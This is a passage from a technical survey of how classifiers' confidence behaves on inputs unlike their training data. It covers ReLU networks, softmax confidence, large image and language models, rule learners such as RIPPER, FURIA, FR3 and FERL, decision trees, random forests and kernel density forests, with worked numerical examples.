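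The mechanism also fails when an unfamiliar input produces large features. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits slightly in the direction that most increased a network's loss. The altered digits were more unfamiliar by the OOD score, yet their features were larger than those of ordinary digits and the predictions moved further from the class frequencies. In the age-estimation task, blurring the faces moved the predictions towards the constant, but adding scattered bright and dark pixels moved them away, towards higher ages. The network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

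A classifier would not become cautious just because its predictions reliably returned to the class frequencies. Kang and colleagues rewarded a network with 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$. On unfamiliar inputs, a network trained to predict rewards therefore falls back on predicting −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and it abstained more often as the photographs became noisier. A standard classifier that always chose the most probable class had no such fallback and almost never abstained.

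### Low and high dimensions

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, reached a similar explanation earlier, and theirs shows how it fits with the ReLU theorem. Let $z$ be the features in the last layer before the class scores. Their simplified formula for the confidence among $K$ classes is

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left(-\lVert z \rVert \left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right)}$$

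The length $\lVert z \rVert$ measures how strongly the features respond, and $\cos\theta$ measures how closely they align with the direction of the best-matching class. The formula assumes the class directions are evenly spread and the input matches all the other classes equally badly.

In a network trained on three kinds of handwritten digit, one digit had a length of 9.0 and a cosine of 0.65, for which the formula gives a confidence of 0.9999. A picture of clothing had a length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.25. The formula gives a confidence of 0.61 for these values, and the network's actual confidence was 0.56.

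Multiplying every pixel of the clothing picture by ten makes the last-layer features of a ReLU network with small biases about ten times as long and keeps their direction roughly the same. Their length is then 15, and the formula gives a confidence of 0.99997. An unfamiliar direction lowers the confidence, but enough magnification outweighs this effect. This is consistent with the theory of Kang and colleagues, which covers only inputs of bounded length.

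An input with only two features can most obviously be unusual by lying further out than the training data, so plots of two-dimensional data mostly show the magnification effect. Such data also leave a network little room to learn distinctive features. Images have thousands of pixels, and an unfamiliar image usually differs in its pattern. Pearce and colleagues illustrated the effect of pattern with a network trained on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels. They gave it about 100 million random patterns, and the ones it most confidently classified as each digit had visible traces of that digit's shape.

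The arrangement of the class directions also matters. When the last layer's weights were fixed in poor arrangements before training, accuracy on three digits stayed above 99%, but the AUROC for distinguishing the digits from pictures of clothing fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.74.

Ulmer and Cinà studied numerical inputs, which can grow without limit. On two interlocking half-moons of points, a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had wide regions of constant uncertainty stretching away from the data. The effect was weaker in an "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. They leave open what happens with categories such as blood group, which cannot keep growing. In a patient record that contains both measurements and categories, a mistyped laboratory value may raise a network's confidence while an unusual combination of categories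 lowers it.

### Six methods on two features

Grefsrud and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of methods in low dimensions. Besides a ReLU ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, evidential deep learning and a Gaussian process, they tested two further methods. One was a ReLU ensemble with "conflictual loss", which pushes equal numbers of networks towards each class so that they disagree where data are scarce. The other, a Dirichlet process mixture, estimates the joint distribution of features and classes. Far from the data, the results on their two main data sets and on the one with identical classes were:

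| Method | Main data sets: probability of class 1 | Main data sets: reported uncertainty | Identical classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network ensemble | About 1 | About 0, with one noisy exception | Probability varied widely |
| Ensemble with conflictual loss | About 1 | About 0 | Probability varied widely |
| Monte Carlo dropout | About 1 | About 0 | Probability varied widely |
| Evidential deep learning | About 1, or noisy around 0.9 | Mostly near 0 | 0.5 with some settings, uncertainty near 0 |
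| Gaussian process | About 0.5 | High | About 0.5, uncertainty near 0 with more data |
| Dirichlet process mixture | Near 0.5, rising with more data | High | About 0.5, high uncertainty |

All six were still reasonably well calibrated on familiar data. The mixture's drift towards 1 was unexpected, because its prior should return it to 0.5. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect numerical errors, since the method works with extremely small densities far from the data.

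The networks' answers on the main data sets were less wrong than they appear, because under the formula that generated the data, the true probability of the dominant class approaches 1 with distance. Class 1 was more common in the outskirts. The networks had no training examples that far out, but their extrapolation happened to match the formula. With identical classes, this coincidence no longer helped, and three of the four network methods gave estimates that depended on the training settings and the direction of the test point.

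### Confident errors in a lower average

In *Examining Trends in Out-of-Domain Confidence*, Qadeer, Chau and colleagues (2021) trained a network to judge whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, then tested it on a harder set of sentence pairs. Average confidence fell from 0.88 to 0.79, while accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.51. The gap between them grew from 10 to 28 percentage points.

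The size of the fall in confidence did not indicate how much accuracy was lost. One CIFAR-10 network was tested on noisy photographs and on photographs faded towards a single shade, selected so that its average confidence was 0.86 on each group. Its accuracy was 0.25 on the noisy photographs and 0.47 on the faded ones. A network trained on handwritten digits was less confident on house numbers and clothing but approached 100% confidence on random noise and blank images.

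Scores that keep growing away from the training data explain only part of networks' high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. A score based on the softmax probabilities separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.884. Replacing it with an estimate of how common the last-layer features were in training raised this to 0.926. The researchers attribute the 4.2-point gain to cases where softmax extrapolated badly or the training classes overlapped, and the remaining 7.4-point gap to a perfect score to unfamiliar images whose last-layer features resembled those of familiar ones. For example, a network trained on clothing gave one handwritten digit a confidence of 1.0 because the digit's feature vector was about as long, and matched a class about as well, as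 that of a real garment.

Networks pre-trained on ImageNet had an average AUROC of 0.995, which suggests that more varied features reduce this overlap. However, that test used other collections, such as satellite images, flowers and pets, which may be easier to tell apart.

Adjusting the scores can also help a lot when familiar and unfamiliar inputs produce different features. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a method that widens the gap between the softmax scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. In one test, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar ones. ODIN cut that share to 4.3%.

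### Large image models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three older ones on ImageNet and on 97 altered versions of it. The recent models were underconfident on familiar photographs. The recent ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 9.4 points. The older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time, with a gap of 3.8 points.

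As the images became more corrupted, the gap between accuracy and confidence grew for the older models and shrank for the recent ones. The recent models' confidence may still have fallen more slowly than their accuracy, because that also shrinks the gap when a model starts out underconfident. For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 86% to 70% and its confidence from 77% to 68%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2.

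Recalibrating a model on familiar images removes that underconfidence. Choosing a suitable temperature cut ConvNeXt's gap on familiar photographs to 1.6 points. But for EVA, another recent model, the same method widened the gap by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two highest levels of corruption, compared with no correction.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on shifted images, such as those from a different scanner, hospital population or location. Models fine-tuned from large pre-trained ones were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. For single models, including a few unrelated pictures of textures when recalibrating also helped. But better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar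 images. As in the ImageNet comparison, the shifted images still belonged to the known classes, so these results do not show how the models respond to objects outside those classes.

### Language models

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to identify for large language models, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. Researchers therefore tend to test hard, unanswerable or incomplete questions instead. Many studies also measure confidence differently, by asking the model to state it as a number in its reply, which may not match the probabilities inside the network.

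*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that the models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Their stated confidence thus changed less than their accuracy as tasks got harder, much as softmax confidence changes less than accuracy when images change.

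Studies have reached conflicting results on whether a language model's stated confidence can identify its errors. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), four families of open models stated higher confidence for fabricated answers than for correct ones, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, so trusting the more confident answers would have been worse than chance. But *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found stated confidence informative in two model families on trivia questions. It also found that rewording the request for a confidence score, without changing its meaning, shifted the scores enough to change which answers passed a threshold. Differences in questions and prompts may therefore explain some of the disagreement.

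*CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. Models trained this way on mathematics problems were also better calibrated on science and trivia questions, but they were still noticeably miscalibrated.

Some inputs should prompt a request for clarification. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one that omitted its subject. The models responded with a request for clarification to only 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, and the guesses could not be identified from their wording.

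## What does a set of rules say about an input that none of its examples resemble?

A neural network computes a score for any input, however strange, while a logical rule outputs only true or false. Kim (2022) argues in *Uncertainty Quantification for Rule-Based Models* that a rule-based classifier therefore has nothing obvious to use as a measure of confidence in a single prediction. The rule "If the applicant has missed two payments, refuse" gives the same result for an applicant who resembles thousands of past applicants as for one who resembles none.

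A common confidence score is the rule's precision, the share of matching training examples that belong to the class the rule predicts. Kim points out that precision is the same for every input the rule matches, and that it is valid only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Counting the rules that match an input gives a score that can vary between inputs, but Kim calls this a heuristic with no statistical interpretation. Another option is to let the matching rules vote. Any confidence score for a set of rules depends on a convention added to the logic, and different conventions can give opposite answers outside the training data.

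### An example with one feature

Suppose that 80 training examples lie evenly between 2 and 10 on a single feature $x$, with class A below 6 and class B from 6 upwards. A classifier has three rules, each with one vote:

- If $x$ is at least 2, vote A.
- If $x$ is at least 6, vote B.
- If $x$ is from 6 up to 10, vote B.

Together, these rules classify all 80 examples correctly. The rule for A is right about only half of the examples it matches, while both rules for B are always right. Here is what three conventions make of four inputs:

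| $x$ | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner's share of the vote | Number of matching rules | Precision of the best matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | none |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 (A) | 1 | 0.5 (A) |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 (B) | 3 | 1 (B) |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (tie) | 2 | 1 (B) |

The vote is tied at 50 because one rule for each class matches (conflict), and at 0 because no rule matches (ignorance). The net vote is zero in both cases, so a program that reports only the net vote does not distinguish them.

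The classifier is less confident at 50 than at 4 if we measure confidence by the share of the vote, but more confident if we measure it by the number of matching rules. If we measure it by precision, the classifier is as confident of B at 50 as at 7.

We could replace the three rules with two, "if $x$ is below 6, vote A" and "if $x$ is at least 6, vote B". These also classify every training example correctly, and they are easier to read. But exactly one rule matches any input, that rule has a precision of 1, and no other rule opposes it, so all three conventions give the same confidence at 50 or a million as at 7. Only the three-rule version can indicate any uncertainty at 50, although both versions fit the training data perfectly.

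### Bounded and unbounded rules

A bounded rule, such as "from 6 up to 10", matches only inputs within a finite region, while an unbounded rule, such as "at least 6", matches inputs arbitrarily far away in some direction.

Take any finite set of rules that compare features with fixed thresholds. Let $R_j$ be the region that rule $j$ matches and $w_j$ the number of votes it casts. The total for class $k$ is

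$$V_k(x) = \sum_{j \text{ votes for } k} w_j \,[x \in R_j]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the rule matches and 0 if it does not. If every rule is bounded and there is no default answer, all the totals are zero far enough from the data. The proof is short: each region fits inside some ball around the origin, and outside the largest of these balls no rule matches.

When an input to a set of unbounded rules moves along a straight line, each feature either stays fixed or moves steadily in one direction, so it crosses any given threshold at most once. Because there are finitely many thresholds, the input eventually crosses its last one. After that, each rule either always matches or never does, and every vote total stays constant. If the rules that still match all vote for one class, the vote stays unanimous however far the input moves.

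As an input moves away from the training data, it eventually enters the last linear region of a ReLU network, where the gap between the class scores usually keeps growing, whereas the votes of a set of rules eventually stop changing. But if the vote is already unanimous by then, the rule-based classifier stays highly confident however far the input moves.

The result for bounded rules is also weaker than it seems. "From 6 up to 10,000" is a bounded rule, and it still predicts B at 50. A rule is bounded only if it has a lower and an upper limit on every feature, which takes six conditions for three numerical features. A rule that restricts income to between 20,000 and 40,000 but has no limits on age can match an applicant aged 400.

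### Why learned rules tend to be unbounded

Few learned rules have that many conditions. In *FURIA*, Hühn and Hüllermeier compared their method of the same name with other rule learners on 45 data sets. FURIA's rules had 2.5 conditions on average, and those of RIPPER, a widely used learner, had 1.7.

The way RIPPER builds a rule explains why the outer limits are missing. It starts with no conditions and repeatedly adds the one with the highest information gain,

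$$\text{gain} = p_r \left(\log_2 \frac{p_r}{p_r + n_r} - \log_2 \frac{p}{p + n}\right)$$

Here $p_r$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of examples the rule matches inside and outside its class, and $p$ and $n$ are the same numbers for a rule without conditions. In the one-feature example, classes A and B have 40 examples each. The rule "at least 6" matches all 40 of B and none of A, for a gain of $40 \times (0 - (-1)) = 40$. Adding "and at most 10" changes neither count, so the gain is still 40. RIPPER stops adding conditions once a rule matches no examples of other classes, so it would not consider the upper limit. If it did include one, its pruning step would probably remove it, because pruning keeps the shorter rule in a tie.

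An upper limit is useful to RIPPER when it excludes examples of another class. If a third class occupied the values from 10 to 14, the rule for B would need to stop at 10, but the rule for the third class could have no upper limit. The rules at the edge of the data are therefore the most likely to have no limit on their outer side, and these are the rules that distant inputs match.

This preference for short rules is deliberate. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) notes that most learners favour simple theories to avoid overfitting and improve accuracy. It contrasts discriminative rules, which quickly separate one category from others, with characteristic rules, which are meant to capture everything the members of a category have in common. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" works well in a zoo, but it sets no limits on size or weight, so it also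 matches a plush elephant. A characteristic rule would include those limits and take longer to read, but the paper argues that such rules are often more interpretable in practice.

Some researchers have tested learners that make rules highly specific when they cover only a few examples. *Small Disjuncts*, a research summary, recounts the argument that the usual preference for the most general rule suits rules covering many examples but not these small ones. The researchers aimed to reduce errors on ordinary data, but a rule that keeps every condition its examples share would also match fewer unfamiliar inputs.

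### Default rules

Even a set of bounded rules can be confident everywhere if it has a default rule, which applies when nothing else matches. RIPPER learns rules for one class after another, starting with the rarest, and makes the most common class the default. In the one-feature example, a classifier could be "if $x$ is from 6 up to 10, B; otherwise, A". It predicts A at 4, where there are examples of A, and also at 50, where there are none. If its confidence is the precision of the default rule, it is equally confident in both cases.

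*FR3* (Hühn and Hüllermeier, 2009) criticises default rules because they eliminate ignorance artificially and can predict a class in regions where nobody has ever observed it.

Kim used RIPPER to train a classifier that decides from wireless signal readings whether a device is in a particular location. The training data contained only cases where the first reading, C1, was above −50. RIPPER learned to answer yes if C2 was at most −53, or if C2 was at most −52 and C1 at most −49, and no otherwise. So when C2 is −60, the answer is yes whatever the value of C1. Because the conditions have no lower limit and the default covers everything else, every possible pair of readings gets an answer, and the rules do not indicate which values of C1 were missing from training. To address this, Kim used a separate model to estimate where the classifier goes wrong.

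More recent methods attach probabilities to the default without removing the problem. In *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024), an "else rule" covers all inputs that no other rule matches and gives them all the same class probabilities. Suppose 100 training examples match no other rule and 97 of them belong to class B. The else rule then predicts B with a confidence of about 0.97 for every unmatched input, including inputs that are nothing like those 100 examples.

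FURIA has no default rule, but it does not abstain either. When no rule matches, it shortens its rules until they do, a technique called rule stretching. For each rule, it drops the first condition that the input fails and all the conditions it learned after that one. It then uses the shortened rule with the highest value of

$$\frac{p + 1}{p + n + 2} \times \frac{k + 1}{m + 2}$$

where $k$ of the original $m$ conditions remain and the shortened rule covers $p$ examples of its class and $n$ others. If a rule keeps one of three conditions and covers 48 examples, all of its own class, the value is $0.98 \times 0.4$, or about 0.39. The second factor penalises rules that needed a lot of stretching, but its purpose is to choose a class, and the user still receives a prediction.

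Rule stretching was more accurate than predicting the most common class on 42 of the 45 data sets. That is a good reason to use it on ordinary inputs, where an unmatched case often lies just outside a suitable rule. But a guess can raise accuracy on familiar data and an admission of ignorance can't, so a developer who optimises for that accuracy will tend to remove the signal that no rule matched, which would be useful on unfamiliar inputs.

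### Reporting conflict and ignorance separately

Hüllermeier and Brinker, in *Learning Valued Preference Structures for Solving Classification Problems*, argue for distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A doctor who tells a patient that the chance of survival is fifty-fifty is expressing the first kind, while a doctor who says they have no experience with the disease is expressing the second. A probability of 0.5 could represent either.

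Hühn and Hüllermeier designed FR3 to report both conflicting evidence and a lack of evidence. It trains a separate classifier for each pair of classes, with rules for both classes and no default rule. R3, an earlier method that FR3 builds on, averaged two classifiers with opposite default rules. When an input matched no rule other than the defaults, R3 gave each class a support of one half, as if the evidence were evenly divided, whereas FR3 gives each a support of zero.

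FR3 uses fuzzy rules, whose conditions can hold to any degree between 0 and 1. A fuzzy version of "at most 5" might hold fully up to 5, hold to a degree of 0.5 at 6.5, and fail from 8 upwards. The support for a class, $s_A$ or $s_B$, is the highest value among its rules of the degree to which the rule matches multiplied by the rule's precision. FR3 then calculates

$$\text{conflict} = \min(s_A, s_B), \qquad \text{ignorance} = 1 - \max(s_A, s_B)$$

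and the remainder, $|s_A - s_B|$, is the preference for the better-supported class. Supports of 0.9 and 0.8 give a preference of 0.1, a conflict of 0.8 and an ignorance of 0.1. Supports of 0.1 and 0 give the same preference of 0.1, but no conflict and an ignorance of 0.9.

Fuzzy rules can be as open-ended as ordinary ones, and FURIA's often are. Its fuzzy condition "at most 5" would hold fully at minus a million. Hühn and Hüllermeier therefore added a step to FR3 that closes open intervals. With this step, a rule matches fully only as far as the most extreme example of its class that it covers. Beyond that point, the match falls linearly, reaching zero at a distance of half the feature's range past the end of that range.

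This step changes the answer at 50 for the pair of rules that split the line at 6. The examples range from 2 to 10 and half that range is 4, so the rule for B matches fully up to 10, by half at 12 and not at all from 14. With a precision of 1, ignorance is 0 at 7, 0.5 at 12 and 1 at 50. It is also 0.5 at 0, which is 2 below the lowest example of A.

If the user requires a single class, FR3 splits the conflict equally and the ignorance in proportion to how common each class was in training. With complete ignorance and 90% of the examples in class A, A gets a score of 0.9. Kang and colleagues found the same fallback in neural networks. A user who read the 0.9 as confidence would miss that no rule supported either class, which FR3 records separately.

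### How well FR3's measures work

Hühn and Hüllermeier tested FR3 on 30 data sets, splitting each at random 100 times into two thirds for training and one third for testing. FR3 was more accurate than R3 on 26 of them. They then rejected inputs whose conflict or ignorance between the two leading classes exceeded a threshold. Rejecting by conflict improved accuracy on the remaining inputs in all 30 data sets, and rejecting by ignorance improved it in all but one, a survey with only 48 cases.

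On a data set about recognising vehicles, FR3 classified 72.6% of all test inputs correctly. When inputs with an ignorance above 0.2 were rejected, 45.7% of the test inputs remained, and FR3 classified 95.1% of those correctly. When inputs were rejected for conflict instead, only 24.9% remained at the same accuracy. On a data set of artificial waveforms, the two measures did about equally well. Rejecting inputs for ignorance raised accuracy from 79.8% to 93.7% and kept 55.8% of the inputs, while rejecting them for conflict raised it to 93.4% and kept 50.1%.

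The splits were random, so the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training data. The results therefore show that ignorance identifies difficult inputs of a familiar kind, but not how it responds to unfamiliar ones. The closing step suggests that ignorance should rise when a feature used by the rules takes an extreme value, but this step closes only the intervals a rule already has. For handwritten digits with 64 features, FR3's rules used 2.29 features on average, and an extreme value in any feature a rule did not use would not affect whether that rule matched.

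A gap between rules is also different from a gap in the data. Hüllermeier and Brinker stress that ignorance depends on the model's assumptions as well as on where the examples lie. They define it by the range of predictions from all the models that fit the data. Suppose the model is a single threshold, with class A below it and class B above. In the one-feature example, every threshold that fits the data is close to 6, so all of them give B at 50. By this definition there is no ignorance at 50, however far that input is from the examples. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether a single threshold really separates the classes.

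### Closing the same rules and testing them outside the data

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) provide the most direct evidence on boundedness in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*. Their method, FERL, learns a decision tree with soft boundaries, in which each path to a leaf is a fuzzy rule. If a rule matches to a degree of 0.7, it contributes 0.7 to the class probabilities at its leaf and 0.3 to ignorance. FERL uses Dempster's rule, a standard formula for merging evidence, to combine the matching rules. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) takes a similar approach, with an "I don't know" share that grows where training data are sparse.

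FERL normally limits each rule to the feature values seen in training at that point in the tree, with a margin over which the match fades to zero. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez turned these limits on and off in the same trained trees, so nothing else about the rules changed:

| | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar inputs | 82.00% | 81.99% |
| Average total match on familiar inputs | 100% | 99.67% |
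| Average total match outside the training range | 100% | 7.28% |
| AUROC of ignorance for detecting inputs outside the range | 0.23 | 0.99 |

The accuracy figures cover 30 data sets, and the tests outside the training range cover seven. Without limits, FERL usually assigned less ignorance to inputs outside the training range than to inputs inside it, which is why its AUROC was 0.23.

The formula suggests why. An input exactly on a soft boundary might match a rule for A and a rule for B to a degree of 0.5 each. Dempster's rule then assigns a third to A, a third to B and a third to ignorance. Far from the boundary, one rule matches fully and the other not at all, so ignorance is zero. Inputs far from the training data tend to lie far from every boundary. Much like a neural network, unbounded fuzzy rules can therefore grow more confident outside the data, until one rule matches fully. If bounds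 on that rule reduce its match to 0.07, ignorance rises to 0.93.

The amount of ignorance also depends on how FERL combines its evidence, which supports Kim's point about conventions. On familiar data, average ignorance was 0.07% when FERL used every node of the tree and 22.93% when it used only the leaves. With a more cautious formula for combining the same leaves, it was 37.19%.

In another test, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez added random noise to every feature, with a standard deviation equal to the feature's own, and FERL's accuracy fell to 50.2%. They also used the model to produce sets of possible classes in two ways, both calibrated to include the right class 90% of the time on familiar data. Under the noise, sets based on ordinary probabilities stayed at about 1.1 classes and included the right class only 55.0% of the time. Sets based on FERL's evidence grew from 1.35 to 4.10 classes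 and included the right class 77.3% of the time, still short of the intended 90%.

Like any range check, these limits miss new classes whose features are all within the usual range. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez left one class at a time out of training and found that ignorance was uninformative, because the rules still matched. For such cases, FERL adds a model of the features that each rule does not use and measures how unusual their values are. This score had an average AUROC of 0.777, about the same as the 0.774 for distance to the nearest training examples. With a threshold that accepted 95% of inputs from known classes, it rejected 36.5% of inputs from the omitted class. The signal comes from an added estimate of where the training data lie, much like the density models that Meinke and Hein added to a neural network.

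## How confident are decision trees and forests outside their data?

Every possible input to a decision tree reaches exactly one leaf, the end point of a path through the tree, because each condition splits a region into two parts that together cover all of it. Each path is a rule, so exactly one rule always matches. Conflict (matching rules that disagree) and ignorance (no matching rule) therefore cannot lower a single tree's confidence. This makes trees the main counterexample to the idea that rule-based classifiers become less confident outside their training data.

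### One tree

The usual confidence in class $k$ is its share of the training examples in the leaf $\ell$ that the input reaches:

$$p_k = \frac{n_{\ell k}}{n_\ell}$$

Here $n_\ell$ is the number of training examples in the leaf and $n_{\ell k}$ is the number of those in class $k$. Suppose one leaf covers loan applicants with an income of at least 40,000 and no missed payments, and 98 of its 100 training examples repaid. The tree predicts repayment with a confidence of 0.98 both for an applicant who earns 41,000 and for one whose income was mistyped as 41 billion.

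The small ReLU network described earlier grew more and more confident beyond its training data, whereas a decision tree's confidence stays constant beyond its last split. Suppose a tree trained on similar data splits only at 2, and 50 of the 60 training examples above 2 belong to class A. Its confidence in A would be 0.83 at 4, at 20 and at a million.

Even so, a tree can be more confident on average outside its data than inside it. Suppose the training examples lie evenly between 0 and 10, with only class A below 4, only class B above 6, and an even mixture between. A tree with one leaf for each stretch has confidences of 1, 0.5 and 1, so its average confidence on familiar inputs is 0.9. Every input below 0 or above 10 reaches one of the pure outer leaves and gets a confidence of 1. If ties count as half, using confidence to tell familiar inputs from distant ones gives an AUROC of 0.4, slightly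 worse than chance.

Many forests use trees that keep splitting until each leaf contains a single class, and such a tree has a confidence of 1 everywhere. Adding the imaginary examples described earlier lowers the confidence in leaves with few real examples. But with one imaginary example of each class, the leaf with 98 repaid loans out of 100 still gives a confidence of 0.97. The size of the correction depends on how many training examples are in the leaf, and an input far from the training data can easily reach a leaf with many.

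Green and colleagues point out that a confidence estimate that ignores similarity to the training data will not decrease, however far an input is from that data. One remedy is to store where each leaf's training examples are. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) does this for trees that predict numbers, by fitting a Gaussian process in each leaf. Close to the leaf's examples, the prediction is roughly their average. As the input moves away from them, the Gaussian process determines the prediction instead, and the predicted variance grows.

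### A vote among trees

A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the examples, and usually considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The trees therefore put their boundaries in different places and can disagree in regions without training data.

Take two features, with class A where both lie between 0 and 4, and class B where both lie between 6 and 10. Either feature separates the classes perfectly. Suppose that half of the trees split on the first feature at 5, and the other half split on the second feature at 5:

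| Input | Trees that use feature 1 | Trees that use feature 2 | Forest's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), among the A examples | A | A | 1 |
| (2, 8), in an empty corner | A | B | 0.5 |
| (−100, 100), beyond that corner | A | B | 0.5 |
| (100, 100), beyond the B examples | B | B | 1 |
| (−100, −100), beyond the A examples | A | A | 1 |

The forest's confidence is as low as possible at (2, 8), where each feature has an ordinary value and only the combination is new. Yet it has full confidence at (100, 100), where both features are ten times larger than anything in training.

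The forest is uncertain in the empty corners because its trees split on different features, and this uncertainty disappears if they all split on the same one. If the classes overlapped slightly on feature 2, training would produce more trees that split on feature 1. If 95 of 100 trees did so, the confidence at (2, 8) would be 0.95, even though that corner would still be empty.

More features can make a forest more cautious. If there are ten equally useful features, each tree uses one, and a distant input has a very low or very high value for each feature at random, confidence averages 0.62, compared with 0.75 with two features. But a single faulty sensor has much less effect. If nine features look like class A and the tenth reads a million, nine tenths of the trees still vote for A.

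These votes can also support a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020), Shaker and Hüllermeier recommend trees and forests for measuring both kinds of uncertainty, and show how to apply two general approaches to them. But the estimate depends on which models one compares. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes an experiment with groups of ten forests on a toy problem of predicting numbers. As each forest grew from 1 tree to 64, the forests' predictions differed less, particularly in the gaps between training points.

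In the empty corner, for example, ten single trees would split about five to five at (2, 8), which is strong disagreement. Ten forests of 64 trees would each give a probability near 0.5, so they would agree almost perfectly. A program that compared whole forests would therefore attribute the uncertainty to noise in the data, even though the corner contains no data.

Calibration can also hide disagreement among the trees. If a forest were nearly always right about real digits when 60 of its 100 trees agreed, a calibration method would raise its confidence from 0.6 to almost 1, and would do the same for an image of noise that got 60 votes. This may help explain why the calibrated forest that Green and colleagues tested was so confident about images of noise.

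### Do forests share the fault of neural networks?

Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Discriminative to Kernel Density Graph for In- and Out-of-distribution Calibrated Inference*, argue that forests and ReLU networks are overconfident for the same reason. Both divide the input space into flat-sided regions, though within each region a forest's scores are constant and a ReLU network's are affine. The outermost regions extend without limit, so whatever the model learned at the edge of the training data also determines its answers beyond it.

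In an early version of the paper, Dey and colleagues tested this on five artificial data sets with two features. Each had 10,000 training points in a square of side 2, divided equally between two classes. The forests had 500 trees with pure leaves, and the networks had four hidden layers of ten units. The unfamiliar points came from the surrounding area, out to a square of side 10. Both kinds of model had an average confidence close to 1 there, but their AUROC differed a great deal:

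| Data set | Random forest | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Four clusters in a checkerboard pattern | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Two spirals | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Two concentric circles | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Two waves | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Two polynomial curves | 0.82 | 0.08 |

The networks were usually more confident on the distant points than on familiar ones, as the ReLU theorem predicts. The forests were better at ranking distant points below familiar ones by confidence on all five data sets, and beat chance on four. So the common reason explains why average confidence is high in both, but not why they rank inputs differently. Slight disagreement among 500 trees is enough to rank a distant point below familiar ones, even if its confidence is still close to 1.

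The forest did worst on the concentric circles. In that data set, one class surrounds the other, so the outer class is the nearest one in every direction beyond the data. The trees therefore probably made similar predictions there.

The early version also compared the models with people. Dey and colleagues recruited 150 participants online and kept 126 who had paid attention. Each participant saw 100 plots of labelled points and estimated the class probability of a new point, which could lie well outside the others. Along a line through the spirals, the participants' average estimates returned to about 0.5 beyond the data. The forest and a network with one hidden layer became more confident there than within the data. The participants' estimates are not necessarily right, since some patterns do continue beyond the data.

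### Kernel density forests

Dey and colleagues propose a kernel density forest, which replaces the constant in each region with a Gaussian bump that fades with distance. Training begins with an ordinary forest. Two inputs belong to the same cell if they reach the same leaf in every tree. The method keeps only the cells that contain training examples and gives each one a bump. The bump is centred on the average of the cell's examples, and its width along each feature matches their spread.

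To classify a new input, the method finds the nearest cell. Instead of ordinary distance it can use what Dey and colleagues call geodesic distance, the share of trees in which two inputs reach different leaves. If $r$ is the nearest cell, the estimated density of class $y$ at the input is

$$\hat f_y(x) = \frac{n_{ry}}{n_y}\, G_r(x) + \frac{b}{\log n}$$

where $n_y$ of the $n$ training examples belong to class $y$, $n_{ry}$ of those lie in the cell, $G_r$ is the bump and $b$ is a small constant. Multiplying each density by the frequency of its class and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the class probabilities.

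Far from the data, the bump is practically zero and only the constant remains. The constant is the same for every class, so it cancels, and the probabilities return to the class frequencies. Suppose two classes are equally common and 98% of the examples in the nearest cell belong to class A. The confidence in A is 0.97 if the two classes' bump terms add up to 100 times the constant, 0.66 if they add up to the constant itself, and 0.50 if they add up to a hundredth of it.

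On the five data sets in the table, kernel density forests had an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99. The final version of the paper, *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (2025), drops that comparison and the human participants. Its simulations use the same square of side 2 but add an empty border, extending it to a square of side 4, and measure confidence at increasing distances from the centre. The confidence of the kernel density forests approached 0.5 as distance increased, while their accuracy on familiar inputs was about the same as that of the original forests. In a simulation with many features, geodesic distance worked better than ordinary distance.

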